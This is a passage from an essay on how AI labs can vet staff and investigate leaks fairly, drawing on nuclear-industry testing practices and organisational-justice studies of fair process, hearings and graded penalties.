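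Staff do not always accept such checks, however. Some workers at the Diablo Canyon plant in California challenged random testing through their union and lost in court. Scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories objected much more strongly when the Department of Energy planned to give thousands of them polygraph tests around 2000. A 2003 National Research Council review supported their doubts. In its hypothetical example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, a polygraph sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also wrongly flag almost 1,600 innocent people. The department later cut back its use of the tests.

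A likely explanation is that staff could see why a drug test protects people around plutonium, and could contest a mistaken result. An innocent person who fails a polygraph has no good way to prove the result wrong. Research on drug testing gives this explanation some support. Kevin Murphy and colleagues (1991) found that people considered tests more acceptable for jobs in which impaired workers could endanger others. Mary Konovsky and Russell Cropanzano (1991) surveyed 195 employees of a pathology laboratory that tested its staff for drugs. Those who considered the testing procedure fair trusted management more and were more committed to their employer. The perceived fairness of the results didn't predict these attitudes. However, people who already trusted their managers may have been more inclined to consider the procedure fair.

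We also hear mostly from people who took these jobs, since those who hated the idea of random tests could work elsewhere. AI researchers have more choice of employer than weapons designers, so a lab that copied the nuclear rules might lose more people. The lab could limit the strictest checks to the few people who can access the weights, publish what the checks involve, and apply them to executives with the same access.

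### How to investigate a leak fairly

Even with good controls, a lab will sometimes have to find out who leaked something. In the best experiment on fair process at work, Susan Taylor and colleagues (1995) randomly assigned employees of a US state agency either to its usual performance reviews or to a system with clear standards set in advance, a chance to respond, and judgments based on evidence. Employees under the new system received lower ratings on average, yet considered their reviews fairer. A poor review is much less serious than an accusation of leaking, so the result may not apply to leak investigations. The experiment also tested the three features together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

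A fair inquiry therefore requires rules written long before anyone leaks. They should give examples of what staff may discuss with reporters, regulators and outside evaluators, and name someone who can answer questions. Anthropic already lets employees ask informally about possible violations of its safety policy, and a lab could let staff ask about confidentiality in the same way.

When investigators suspect someone, they should first preserve the logs and, if the risk is serious, suspend the person's access while keeping them on full pay. They should then put the allegation in writing, stating what information the person allegedly disclosed, when, to whom, and which rule this broke. An employee can answer a specific claim, such as "you sent this file to a reporter on 3 May", but not a general statement of distrust. If the evidence is secret, the company can show it to the employee in a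 secure room.

Next, the employee gets a chance to reply before anyone decides. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) gave students a task with a set goal. Students who could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal considered the process fairest. Those who could speak only afterwards, when their opinion couldn't change the goal, still considered it fairer than those who couldn't speak at all. A company could abuse this finding by holding hearings for show. The better reason to listen is that the employee may know something the logs don't record, such as a manager's spoken permission.

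Someone outside the employee's reporting line should then decide, particularly if the employee has criticised the managers involved. Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal would have been easier to defend if someone unconnected to his security memo had made the decision. The nuclear rules require similar independence. In Tom Tyler's surveys of Chicago residents, people judged whether police and courts had treated them fairly partly by whether officials seemed honest and unbiased. A small lab might have to ask a board member or an outside lawyer to decide.

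Graded penalties let the lab warn an employee who sends a careless email, but dismiss one who sells secrets and call the police. There is less evidence for this step, but if dismissal is the only penalty, managers may ignore small breaches, as most of the restaurant managers did with thefts by their waiters. The lab should treat lying to investigators as a separate and more serious offence, much as nuclear plants do with tampering.

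A fair dismissal process may also protect the company from the person it dismisses. Lind, Jerald Greenberg and colleagues (2000) interviewed almost 1,000 people who had lost their jobs. About 1% of those who felt very fairly treated took legal action, compared with 17% of those who felt very unfairly treated. Some of the second group probably had stronger cases, so more polite treatment wouldn't have prevented all the claims.

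Finally, the lab explains the outcome to its staff. It can leave out the person's name and the secret and still say which rule they broke, roughly what they did, whether they had been warned, and who reviewed the decision. In the case of the three OpenAI researchers, if the company could truthfully have said that "someone sent an unreleased design to a competitor after a written warning", safety staff would have known that they could keep talking to METR.
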